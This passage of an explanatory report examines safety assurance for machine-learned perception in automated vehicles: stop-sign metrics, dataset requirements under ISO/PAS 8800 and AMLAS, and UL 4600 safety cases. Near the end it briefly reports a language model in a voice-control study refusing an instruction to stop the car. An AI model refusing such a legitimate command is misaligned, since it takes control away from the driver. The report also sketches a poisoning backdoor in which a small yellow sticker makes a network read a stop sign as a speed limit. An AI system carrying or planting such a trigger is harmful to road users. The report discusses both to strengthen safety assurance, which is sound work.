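- It must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

The second requirement matters because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The third helps prevent the car from obeying a sign meant for a different road.

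Hawkins then translates all three into a common machine-learning score, mean average precision. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps enough with the true box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The network also gives each detection a confidence value. If developers accept detections with lower confidence, the network finds more of the signs (higher recall), but usually a larger share of its detections are wrong (lower precision). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over several types of object or several overlap thresholds.

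The network must score at least 0.90 for stop signs and maintain that score across a range of conditions: four levels each of rain and fog, four settings for glare, three levels of ambient light, obstructions that cover up to 50% of the sign, and damage from none to severe. These conditions give 1,728 combinations, though some may never occur.

The developers start from a network previously used in an automated truck and train many candidate models. Among those that meet both machine-learning requirements, they choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team assemble the verification images. The images include extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

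Fog is particularly difficult for this car's camera, so the testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5, but Hawkins does not say how much real fog this level represents, so the result does not show that the network works in the "high" fog named in its requirement. He also wants the network to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but reports no results for human drivers.

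If the network could not handle fog as thick as the requirement specifies, the developers would return to an earlier phase. They could add data, change the design or agree with the vehicle team that the car will drive only in lighter fog. The car would then have to recognise when the fog is too thick. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a machine-learned detector for this purpose will make errors of its own. The car would also need a safe response when fog arrives suddenly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues for requiring an acceptably safe response whenever an unforeseen event forces a vehicle out of its operational design domain at short notice.

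### What 95% of frames means for a missed sign

The first safety requirement is less clear than it looks because it is stated per frame, while the risk depends on whether the car responds to each sign. Suppose the network examines 20 frames of each sign and has an independent 5% chance of missing it in each frame. The chance of missing it in all 20 is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. Even if the car needs ten detections before it stops, it would get too few for only about one sign in two billion.

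Now suppose a branch partly covers one sign in 20, and the network misses that sign in every frame but detects all the others every time. It still detects signs in 95% of frames, but the car now drives past one stop sign in 20. The table adds a case in between:

| How the misses occur | Frames with a detection | Signs missed in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 95% | About 1 in 10²⁶ |
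| One sign in 100 missed throughout, other misses independent | 95% | 1 in 100 |
| One sign in 20 missed throughout, no other misses | 95% | 1 in 20 |

All three networks meet the requirement, but a car that passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles misses almost none in the first case and five in the last.

Real misses are likely to cluster, because successive frames show the same sign behind the same branch in the same weather. Madala, the UL Solutions engineer, also notes that a network can give the same wrong answer every time it receives the same input. In Tempe, the classification changed repeatedly over 5.6 seconds but was never correct.

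Czarnecki and Kuwajima find that ISO 21448 lacks the concepts to describe sequences of errors. If the network misses an obstacle in one frame, the car can make up for it by braking harder a moment later, but repeated misses during the approach can cause a crash. They propose limits on patterns over time, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected while the car approaches it. For the stop sign, such a requirement might allow at most one sign in 100,000 to remain undetected for more than a second after the car comes within 80 m. This would count signs, as the original limit per 1,000 miles does, but would also take account of when the car detects each sign. The 95% rule gives a frame at 5 m, when it is too late to stop, the same weight as a frame at 79 m.

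The requirement on false detections has a similar problem and is also ambiguous. It may mean that the network must be right in more than 99% of frames without a stop sign. At ten frames a second, that would still allow a false detection every ten seconds on average. The tracking software could discard isolated errors, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign might cause a false detection in every frame. The requirement could also mean that the network must not report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence, which would set no limit on less confident false detections.

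### One score for three requirements

Hawkins acknowledges that developers who use a composite score need to understand how it reflects each of the three requirements. Suppose a network detects the stop sign in 90% of the relevant images with no false detections, but never finds it in the other 10%, however low the developers set the confidence threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, even though the safety requirement was to detect the sign in 95% of those images.

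The score can also miss false detections. Average precision depends on how detections rank by confidence, so false detections that all rank below the correct ones do not lower it. The car may still react to them, depending on the confidence threshold the developers set for road use. The score can also miss false detections if the test set has few images without a stop sign, although most road images contain none.

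Position is the hardest of the three to capture in this way. Suppose the test accepts a 50% overlap between boxes, a common threshold, and the car estimates distance from the apparent size of the sign. A box with the correct centre and shape but only half the correct area would just pass. Its sides would be about 71% of their true length, so a sign 80 m away would seem to be 113 m away, an error of 33 m when only 1.2 m is permitted. A car that takes the distance from a map or a laser sensor would avoid this problem.

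Hawkins does call for a check on position, in which developers calculate distances from the images and show that an overlap too small to pass the score also violates the 1.2 m limit. Taken literally, this check would show that a failing score implies a position error above 1.2 m. The safety argument depends on the reverse, that any position error above 1.2 m leads to a failing score.

An average can also hide weak results for particular groups. Madala gives the example of a pedestrian detector that is 95% accurate overall but may be considerably less accurate for some age groups or styles of clothing. Similarly, a stop-sign detector could score 0.90 across all conditions and still do badly on damaged signs in the dark. It would be safer to use the composite score to compare candidate models, and then test the chosen model against each safety requirement separately and under each important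 condition. Even then, somebody has to connect the results to an acceptable accident rate for the vehicle, which Madala calls an open question.

### Rare events and monitoring in service

A requirement stated per sign is harder to verify. If a network detects every one of *n* independently chosen signs, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand signs would support a claim of 0.3%, no matter how many frames the camera recorded of each. A claim of one miss in 100,000 would require about 300,000 signs without a miss, or three million miles of driving at 100 signs per 1,000 miles. The developers could not simply apply the result to a retrained network.

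The calculation also assumes that the test signs represent those the car will meet later. The National Academies conclude that some assumptions behind the validity of learned components cannot be checked before deployment, particularly those about recognising unfamiliar objects. They add that training tends to accept more errors in rare situations in exchange for fewer in common ones. Testers can collect rare cases deliberately, as in the stop-sign example, and learn a good deal about how the network handles them. But such a collection no longer reflects ordinary traffic, so to calculate misses per 1,000 miles from it, testers would need to know how often each condition occurs on the road.

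Data from cars in service can fill part of this gap. ISO 21448 gained a clause on the operation phase in 2022, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers it in Clause 14. The contents published by ISO include collecting field data, evaluating the risk, retraining and re-approving the AI system, and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. The National Academies call this an "outer loop" and consider it necessary wherever a system will meet new kinds of objects. A fleet gathers data quickly. If 10,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles a year and pass stop signs at the same rate as before, they pass ten million signs a year, and a miss rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 100 misses.

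A car that overlooks a stop sign has no detection to record, so the manufacturer needs another way to find out about those misses, such as a map of known signs or a record of drivers who braked when the system did not. Software that looks for unfamiliar objects would help only partly. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may treat a new object as familiar if the object differs only in other features.

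Monitoring also produces its evidence after release, when people on the road already bear the risk. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when this can only make a collision less severe. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active during tests. Uber could have made all these changes before the crash if it had analysed what its system would do when someone crossed outside a crosswalk.

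## What must be shown about training data and its origin?

A stop-sign detector learns most of its behaviour from the photographs its developers train it on. If none shows a stop sign in heavy rain, the detector may miss stop signs in those conditions, even if the developers do everything else well. ISO/PAS 8800 calls such a gap a dataset insufficiency, a shortcoming of the data that can make a learned component violate a safety requirement. Clause 11 deals with finding and closing these gaps.

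### What Clause 11 requires

In his stop-sign example for BSI, Hawkins lists the clause's binding requirements. Developers must define a lifecycle for their datasets, from gathering or creating the data through safety analysis, verification and validation to maintenance. They must identify the properties of the data that matter for safety. They must search for dataset insufficiencies, find the root causes and determine whether any could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement. They must then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate these insufficiencies, and link them to the AI safety requirements. None of these requirements sets a minimum number of images or a maximum rate of labelling errors.

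*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that the link to the AI safety requirements also connects the dataset to requirements from the older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For the stop-sign detector, a limit on missed signs for the whole vehicle leads to a requirement that the network work in rain, which in turn leads to a requirement that the dataset include images taken in rain.

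Safety analysis is the longest part of the clause. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes four methods that engineers can borrow from conventional safety work. In one, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. For the stop-sign detector, "no" might prompt someone to ask whether the dataset has no night images. If so, the root cause may be that the collection team only drove during office hours. The network could then miss signs in the dark and fall short of the required 95% of frames. The developers would write a requirement for a minimum number of night images and send the collection team out again after sunset.

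The dataset lifecycle follows a V, like the lifecycle in ISO 26262. Verification checks the data against the written requirements, while validation checks whether they suit their intended use. One sample requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues calls for at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated would fail verification, while 10,000 annotated images of a single street would pass but could still fail validation. Another requirement excludes any image in which more than 70% of a pedestrian is hidden. This may make the labels more reliable, but it also removes images of a child just stepping out from behind a parked van.

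After release, many developers add cases that the network got wrong to the dataset and retrain the network. Tesla's system for this had taken in more than 9 billion miles of driving data by early 2026, according to Abbaspour and colleagues. When a dataset keeps changing, developers have to record which version each network was trained on. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a new error came from new data.

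### Origin, coverage and labels

People who call a dataset "good" may mean quite different things. Data provenance is the record of where the data came from, how people collected, labelled and changed them, and who did so. Representativeness is how well the data match the conditions that the car will meet. Label accuracy is whether the boxes and names attached to the images are correct. A dataset can do well on one of these and badly on another, as some typical cases show:

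| Data | Provenance | Representativeness for British roads | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own summer photographs of German roads, with labels checked twice | Known | Weak, especially for winter | High |
| Images from a driving simulator | Fully recorded | Uncertain, because simulated scenes differ from real ones | Exact, because the software placed each sign |
| Millions of captioned pictures from the web | Mostly unknown | Possibly wide, but hard to measure | Uneven |

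ISO/PAS 8800 names nine safety properties of datasets, which Abbaspour and colleagues list as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The list does not include provenance. They take accuracy to include the quality of the labels. A developer would have trouble justifying a decision to ignore either accuracy or representativeness, since both are listed.

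Clause 11 explicitly demands traceability between requirements. A team can trace "images of stop signs in heavy rain" to the requirement that the network must work in rain without knowing who took the photographs. But several other rules are hard to meet without provenance. Developers can hardly find the root cause of a gap if nobody recorded how the team gathered the images. They must also keep evidence of what each phase of the lifecycle produced. Traceability as a property of the dataset comes even closer to requiring provenance, since Abbaspour and colleagues take it to mean that other people can reconstruct how developers used the data.

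They also rated public driving datasets on the nine properties. For three well-known ones, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, they found explicit evidence of traceability but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. The publishers describe their sensors and file formats in detail but give no measured rate of labelling errors and no targets for coverage.

The origin of data matters even to someone who only cares about test results, because it helps establish independence, the absence of leaks between training and test data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study that found that nuScenes and another dataset, Argoverse 2, often include the same places in their training and test sets. When the researchers separated the sets by location, the scores of software that draws road maps from sensor data dropped significantly. They could only do this because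 they knew where the cars had driven.

### What ISO 21448, UL 4600 and AMLAS ask

ISO 21448 requires less, because the annex that discusses machine learning is not binding (ISO, 2022). The binding clauses still affect training data indirectly. If a network misses pedestrians in unusual coats, the manufacturer must address that functional insufficiency, and one way is to collect more pictures of such coats.

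An online summary of UL 4600, entitled *UL 4600*, lists requirements for training data quality, label accuracy and dataset management. Since the standard sets no pass/fail criteria, the manufacturer has to argue in its safety case that the labels are accurate enough.

The most detailed instructions come from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the York method behind SMIRK's safety case. It is not a standard. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its data stage, with the same stop-sign detector as their example. Developers first write data requirements under four headings:

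- relevance, or how well the data match the vehicle and its surroundings
- accuracy, mainly of the labels
- balance, or whether each type of object has enough samples
- completeness, or whether the data cover all the conditions in which the network has to work.

Developers then explain in a report why data that meet these requirements should be sufficient to train a safe network. Next they create the development, internal test and verification data, and record in a data generation log how and why they collected, processed and supplemented the images. This log serves as a provenance record, though it isn't called one. Finally, they check the datasets against the requirements and use the results as evidence in the safety argument. Paterson and colleagues also expect developers to argue that any existing dataset they reuse is suitable.

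### German photographs for British roads

The detector in the BSI example is meant for the United Kingdom, but its developers have about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign. Hawkins sets five data requirements and reports how the developers checked each of them:

| Requirement | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| The images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | Compared the two cameras and found similar performance and identical resolution |
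| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Looked for irrelevant German signs and removed them |
| Each box contains the entire sign, including any hidden part | Trained the labellers and checked a random sample |
| Each sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of samples | Merged several rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the many speed signs |
| The samples represent each viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Found too few images with heavy rain and added artificial ones |

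Hawkins notes that the camera requirement also covers the camera's position on the vehicle. The reported check covers only performance and resolution, although a camera on the roof of a van captures a sign from a different angle than one behind the windscreen of a small car.

Even after the German signs that Britain lacks are removed, the dataset is still missing British signs that Germany doesn't use, such as the one with the words "GIVE WAY". Some signs also look alike but differ in meaning. The number 50 in a red circle means 50 km/h (about 31 mph) in Germany and 50 mph in Britain. Anyone who reuses the labels therefore has to know which country they came from, because otherwise signs like this one would be labelled wrongly. German photographs of stop signs are easier to defend, because both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP".

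The rule on boxes accepts a box twice as wide as the sign, because such a box still contains the entire sign. But box size affects both the network's score and any distance the car calculates from it. An upper limit on the size would fix this. The random check is also limited. If it covers 300 boxes and finds no mistake, the error rate could still be about 1% by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for missed signs, or 520 wrong boxes among 52,000. Most mistakes probably concern half-hidden signs, because the labellers have to guess where the edges are. These signs may be rare in a random sample, so they need a separate check.

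After the merger, the network can no longer distinguish one wildlife warning from another. This is probably harmless, since a car should slow down for both deer and cattle. But the data no longer strictly meet the requirement for equal numbers of each sign, so the developers should change the requirement and record the reason. Equal numbers also don't match real traffic, where some signs are much more common than others. This balance helps the network learn rare signs, but Hawkins does not want the verification data balanced in the same way.

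The developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests. Hawkins does not say whether they kept all frames of the same sign together. A random split would put almost identical frames in both the training data and the test data, which Abbaspour and colleagues name as a common violation of independence. The network could then score well by memorising a particular sign and the hedge behind it. The independent verification data may reveal the problem later, but by then the developers will have chosen their model using inflated scores. Splitting the data by street would avoid this.

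### What "each viable combination" can mean

The conditions in the robustness requirement, from rain and fog to damaged signs, can be combined in 1,728 ways. Hawkins wants the relevant conditions to be present for every class of sign, and with 43 classes that makes 74,304 combinations of class and conditions. Even if each of the 52,000 images showed a different one, 30% would have no image. With balanced classes, the stop sign would have about 1,200 images, too few to cover its 1,728 combinations.

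The word "viable" allows developers to leave out combinations that cannot occur. Ruling out glare in the dark would remove a quarter of the combinations, and ruling out heavy rain with thick fog would remove a sixteenth of the rest, leaving 1,215. For 43 classes that is 52,245 cells, still slightly more than the number of images. The first exclusion is doubtful, because headlights cause glare at night. A rare combination still belongs in the table unless the car will not drive in those conditions, so developers should give a reason for each one they leave out.

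The developers could also apply the requirement to the dataset as a whole and ignore the classes. Each combination would then have about 30 images on average. But all the images of heavy rain in the dark might show speed limit signs, and the developers would have no evidence that the network had ever trained on a stop sign in those conditions.

Hawkins reports a shortage of a single condition, heavy rain. Counting conditions one at a time is easy because there are only 21 levels (four each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for light, obstruction and damage). But this count would not reveal that the dataset has plenty of rain and plenty of darkness but never both together.

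A workable compromise would be to require every pair of levels for every sign. Each sign has 183 pairs, or 7,869 across all 43 classes, and each image covers 15 of them. Pairs would still miss some difficult combinations of three conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, though the verification images include cases of this kind. Paterson and colleagues accept that completeness is difficult in open environments because there are so many combinations.

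### Artificial rain and glare

The developers fill the gaps by adding artificial weather to existing photographs. They use simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. They then check a random sample of the generated images for relevance and accuracy.

Artificial weather fills cells in the table without adding new signs. A thousand rainy versions of one photograph still show one sign in one place. The generator may also alter the sign, for example by smearing a 30 into an 80, which makes the original label wrong. A person who checks samples can catch this if it is visible, but it is much harder to see whether artificial raindrops affect the network in the same way as real ones. One way to find out would be to generate artificial images at a level of rain for which real photographs exist and compare how often the network misses signs in each set. If the rates differ,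 the artificial images of heavy rain are weak evidence.

The developers also train the network on images with simulated fog, and the testers later verify it on images with artificial haze. If both use similar formulas, the network may have learned to handle only simulated fog and still fail in real fog. Testing it on even a small set of photographs taken in real fog would make the result more convincing.

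Simulators and generative AI also differ in how fully developers can trace their output. A simulator such as CARLA builds a scene from settings that developers can store and reuse, so Abbaspour and colleagues rate it strong for traceability but only partial for representativeness. With generative AI, developers can record the original photograph, the generator's version and its settings. But the generator learned what rain looks like from its own training images, which may be entirely undocumented.

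### Weights from a truck

Training a network from scratch is expensive, so Hawkins's developers start with the weights of a network from an autonomous truck and adjust them with the German photographs. Engineers call this transfer learning. Hawkins argues that the two vehicles encounter similar enough driving scenes for the old weights to speed up training without compromising the safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues give the same reason, stated as a belief. Hawkins does not report comparing the adjusted network with one trained from scratch, which could have shown whether both networks miss the same signs.

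This is the weakest part of the example's data. The truck's images helped shape the finished network, but the developers checked only the German photographs against their five requirements. One of those covers "all images used", which, read literally, includes the truck's. The truck's camera may have been mounted higher, its routes may have had different signs, and its labellers may have drawn boxes around only the visible part of a sign. Further training will probably correct any resulting errors in common conditions, for which there are thousands of new images. Rare conditions have few new images to outweigh the old ones, and it is for these conditions that developers most need to know what the network learned before.

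Inherited weights can also help, because the truck's data may contain situations that the German photographs lack. An informative annex in ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists transfer learning as one of the "training safety measures". Clause 11 applies to the datasets "used in the development of the AI system", but it is unclear from Hawkins's summary whether these include data used to train the network before the project began.

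It may be possible to close the gap in this case. The developers log which network they started from and why, so an assessor can trace the chain back as far as the truck. If the truck's developers kept similar records, the team could ask for them, run the same five checks, and find out whether the truck ever drove past the signs in the verification data.

### Models trained on the web

The chain usually ends much earlier for a foundation model, which a company trains on a very broad range of data and others adapt to many tasks. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examine proposals to let large language models turn a driver's spoken commands into control of the car. They point out that carmakers have no control over such a model's data or training. A carmaker could once require its supplier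 to document a network's development from data collection to testing, but that becomes very difficult when an AI company trained the model on web-scale text for general use.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not obviously exempt pretrained models, since ISO says it is not restricted to specific AI methods. A carmaker might argue that Clause 11 covers only the data it used to adapt the model. The binding requirements would then cover a few thousand documented examples but not the billions that produced most of the model's behaviour. AMLAS does not cover those billions either, because Paterson and colleagues say it is mainly for traditional machine learning and not for large language models.

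A carmaker that trains its own network can also depend on undisclosed data if it uses a foundation model to label its images. Abbaspour and colleagues report that foundation models that outline objects in images reduce manual annotation work by up to about a third. Errors that such a model learned from its training data may then reappear in the carmaker's labels.

Suppliers could disclose more than they do. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition that develops technical standards for the origin of digital content, describes several levels of detail for a model's provenance record, starting with the model, then adding the training data and then further information about how it was trained. NIST, the US standards institute, is drafting a standard for AI documentation and reports that industry expects uniform documents to save time and effort. A carmaker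 could ask for a provenance record in the purchase contract. This would help it judge where the data came from, but would not show that the data suit British roads or are labelled correctly.

### Can tests replace the missing records?

If the records do not exist, a carmaker can still test the finished component. There is a good case for this, because a measured miss rate is direct evidence of how the component performs, whatever its training data, while a well-documented dataset can still produce a poor network. Feakins and colleagues ran four language models in an open-source voice-control system and gave each 30 spoken commands for motorways, intersections and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop, a dangerous fault that the researchers found without seeing any of its training data. They argue that choosing the right model and monitoring it in operation become more important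 when the carmaker has little access to its technical details.

Abbaspour and colleagues are stricter about data. They want objective evidence for each safety property of a dataset and do not accept good benchmark scores instead. The leaks between training and test data support their view, because a high score means little if the network has already trained on the test images. A web-scale dataset may contain any public photograph, including those in a well-known benchmark. Researchers have proposed methods that estimate from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular item. A simpler option is for the carmaker to test the network on photographs of new signs in new places, taken after the supplier has finished training.

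New photographs can replace much of the missing evidence for common conditions, but they are less useful for rare failures, because testers would need hundreds of thousands of signs. If records show that the training data contain hardly any damaged signs at night, testers can concentrate on those. Without records, they have to guess where to look.

Deliberate tampering is even harder to find by testing. For example, someone could alter the training images so that the network reads a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. An ordinary test set contains no such stickers, so the network would pass. Someone who inspected the training data, or knew that an untrusted source had supplied some of it, would have a better chance of noticing the tampering.

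Feakins and colleagues do not claim that tests and monitors close the gap today. In their own safety argument for voice control, they mark the evidence from model evaluation as incomplete and find it unclear how a safety monitor would work. Their experiment, with 30 commands per model, shows that dangerous faults exist but was not meant to measure how often they occur.

A carmaker without the training data also has fewer options after a failed test. Under Clause 11, developers are expected to find the root cause of a dataset insufficiency, but this carmaker can only choose another model, add a monitor or train the existing model further on its own examples. Further training can have unintended effects on a language model even when the examples seem harmless, according to a 2023 finding by Qi and others that Feakins and colleagues cite. The carmaker would therefore have to repeat its tests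 after each round of training. It would also have to repeat them whenever the supplier releases a new version, because it cannot see what has changed in the data.

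## What does UL 4600 add by asking for a safety case?

A developer who follows the ISO documents ends up with a hazard analysis, test results, data records and monitoring plans. UL 4600 requires the developer to connect them in one argument that the vehicle is safe enough to drive without human supervision. The idea for the standard dates from April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Mike Wagner of the safety firm Edge Case Research gave a talk at a UL event, and a UL manager then began discussing a standard with him. Wagner's colleague Philip Koopman, who also taught at Carnegie Mellon University, became the lead technical contributor. Koopman told the magazine that UL 4600 standardizes the safety case rather than the product.

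### Prompts and departures

UL 4600 sets criteria for judging a safety case and leaves the design process to the developer. According to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), a few work products are compulsory, such as a hazard log, but developers may use any reasonable method to find the hazards and do not have to follow a V-model.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how UL 4600 is organised. Chapters 5 to 17 set out what the safety case must cover, in numbered clauses. Each clause has a list of "prompt elements", which are mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, along with pitfalls to avoid. Broadly, a developer may not skip a mandatory prompt and may skip a required one only if it does not fit the vehicle. The developer must document a reason for skipping a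 highly recommended prompt, and recommended prompts are optional.

UL 4600's prompts fill hundreds of pages and include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre marks on fresh asphalt. Koopman calls them a list of "Did you think of that?" questions and says developers have to deal only with those that matter for their vehicle.

Developers will often want to exclude a difficult situation from the operational design domain. UL (2023) allows this, but they have to argue that the exclusion is safe. For example, a taxi service that does not operate in snow still has to cope with snow that nobody forecast. Its developer might argue that the car can stop in its lane, and show that snow is so rare in that city that an occasional stop in traffic is an acceptable risk.

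*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that one of UL 4600's highly recommended prompts is to add up the risks of the whole vehicle. In a HARA under ISO 26262, by contrast, engineers rate hazardous events one at a time. Suppose a vehicle has 200 hazards, and each causes one death per billion kilometres. Each risk looks small on its own, but together the hazards cause one death every five million kilometres.

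### The prompts on machine learning

UL (2021) explained in a letter to NIST that its usual prescriptive approach to product safety was not practical for autonomous products. UL 4600's sections on sensing, perception and machine learning therefore list topics for the safety case without prescribing how to build or test a network.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the draft of UL 4600 that UL's committee voted on in December 2019. The developer must claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well, and support this with at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports that are not there). Other relevant metrics are optional. The draft, which UL (2019) released publicly, is almost identical to the first edition.

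The developer has to choose the acceptable rates and defend them. If SMIRK were a driverless system, its developers would have to explain why a 7% miss rate for pedestrians within 50 m is low enough, perhaps because a radar catches most of the pedestrians SMIRK misses. They would also have to address the effects of incomplete or biased training data. Unlike Part 6 of ISO 26262, UL 4600 would not require them to explain why they had left out a code walk-through.

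### A pedestrian detector and an umbrella

Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented the standard for Edge Case Research, match each part of a safety case to a question: claims to "What does safe mean?", arguments to "Why do we think it's safe?", and evidence to "Where's the data?" Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top divided into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

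A small, invented branch of such a tree, for a driverless taxi, might look like this:

- **Claim:** on the streets where the taxi operates, in daylight and in any weather except snow, the camera network overlooks fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000.
- **Argument:** the network achieved this rate in a test, and the people in the test were like those the taxi will meet.
- **Evidence:** the developers filmed 3,000 different pedestrians on those streets, and the network detected all of them in time for the taxi to stop.

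By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 detections without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%. Then a reviewer notices that the developers filmed only on dry days and that none of the 3,000 people had an open umbrella. This is a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. If 2% of the pedestrians on those streets over the year carry an open umbrella, and the network misses all of them, the true miss rate is at least 2%, twenty times the claimed limit. The test results are still correct, but the argument fails because the people in the test did not represent those the taxi will meet.

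The developers could film people with umbrellas and, if necessary, retrain the network. They could also take the taxis off the road when it rains, but then they would have to argue that the cars can handle a sudden shower.

### Safety performance indicators

No reviewer will think of every unusual case, so UL 4600 also requires developers to check their claims against data from the road, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to correct the safety case. Developers may measure how smoothly a car corners for passengers' comfort, but that measurement is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it. Similarly, a camera's 1%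 miss rate is not an SPI until the developers have worked out how good that camera has to be in combination with the other sensors.

The taxi's developers could count the pedestrians whom the laser sensor tracked but the camera network never detected, and set a threshold of one in 1,000. In the first rainy week, the laser sensor might still detect people under umbrellas whom the camera network missed, which would push the rate far above the threshold, possibly before the taxi hit anyone. This rate is a leading indicator because it gives warning before serious harm, while collisions are a lagging indicator. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 expressly rules out relying on lagging indicators alone.

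Developers have to track rare events across the whole fleet, because a single car's record is too short to show how often they happen. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million km, and one happens within the fleet's first 10 million km. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one incident by then is about 10%, so it could be bad luck. The chance of two or more is only about 0.5%, so after a second incident the developers should assume that the claim is false.

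The response depends on the risk. Ratiu and colleagues mention lowering speeds, closing certain areas to the vehicles, grounding the fleet, and changing the software or its training data. When developers update the software, UL 4600 requires them to consider whether the indicators need updating too.

An indicator can show that a claim is false but not that it is true. If the camera and the laser sensor both miss a person, the taxi's indicator records nothing. Ratiu and colleagues, who work at two Volkswagen companies and two German universities, list eleven such doubts about relying on SPIs. For instance, a safety case may contain too many claims for each to have an indicator, and a warning may come too late to act on. They propose further indicators to monitor the first set. One would flag any loss on the road that no lower-level indicator had predicted. This would help developers improve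 the first set, but only after the loss had happened.

### Who checks the argument

UL 4600 provides for two checks. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains that experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside firm.

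In the taxi example, an auditor who checked only completeness and traceability would find a claim, an argument and a test report, all correctly linked. To notice the missing umbrellas, someone has to ask what the test left out, and under this division of work that is mainly the job of the developer's own experts.

The public may never learn the result of an assessment. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". There is no certificate, and the developer does not have to publish the safety case or the assessment report. The report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements but does not reveal what is in the safety case.

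### A persuasive document or a safe vehicle

This arrangement invites the criticism that a developer can succeed by writing well. The standard's definitions make the problem worse, because a vehicle counts as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case determines what is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, which Koopman co-wrote, acknowledges that this gives the people who write a safety case latitude to decide what "safe" means. They also choose the evidence, and people who set out to show that a vehicle is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

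UL took its definition of a safety case from a British military standard. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the safety case had missed the danger and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Koopman says developers are free to choose how they make a vehicle safe but must follow the standard's rules when they explain why it is safe. In Ansys' *UL4600 Making the Case*, he adds that they must measurably show that they follow their own safety case, and that even as much testing as is practical is not enough without good engineering, feedback from the road and a strong safety culture. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, described a safety case as continuing work rather than a test that a company passes once. UL is more modest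 in a statement quoted in The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, which calls a safety case "just one of many important parts" of safety assurance and says developers should use it together with other standards and test methods.

These replies are partly persuasive. The prompts make it harder to overlook a known danger, and if a developer commits to a threshold in advance, the fleet's data can prove it wrong. But the developer chooses the indicators and thresholds, and UL 4600 does not require it to show the data to anyone outside. A weak argument is more likely to be noticed if someone who can keep the vehicle off the road also reads it.

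### Safety cases in regulation

Government authorities are now taking on that role. In the week of 22–26 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries with a different legal system for approving cars.

The draft UN Regulation and global technical regulation (GTR) on automated driving both require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview of the drafts, explains that manufacturers must use claims, arguments and evidence to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. After release, manufacturers must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety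 events to the authorities. Unlike UL 4600, the UN rules thus provide an outside reviewer and set a level of safety. However, they give no accident rate for the competent and careful driver, so manufacturers and authorities still have to agree on what would count as proof.

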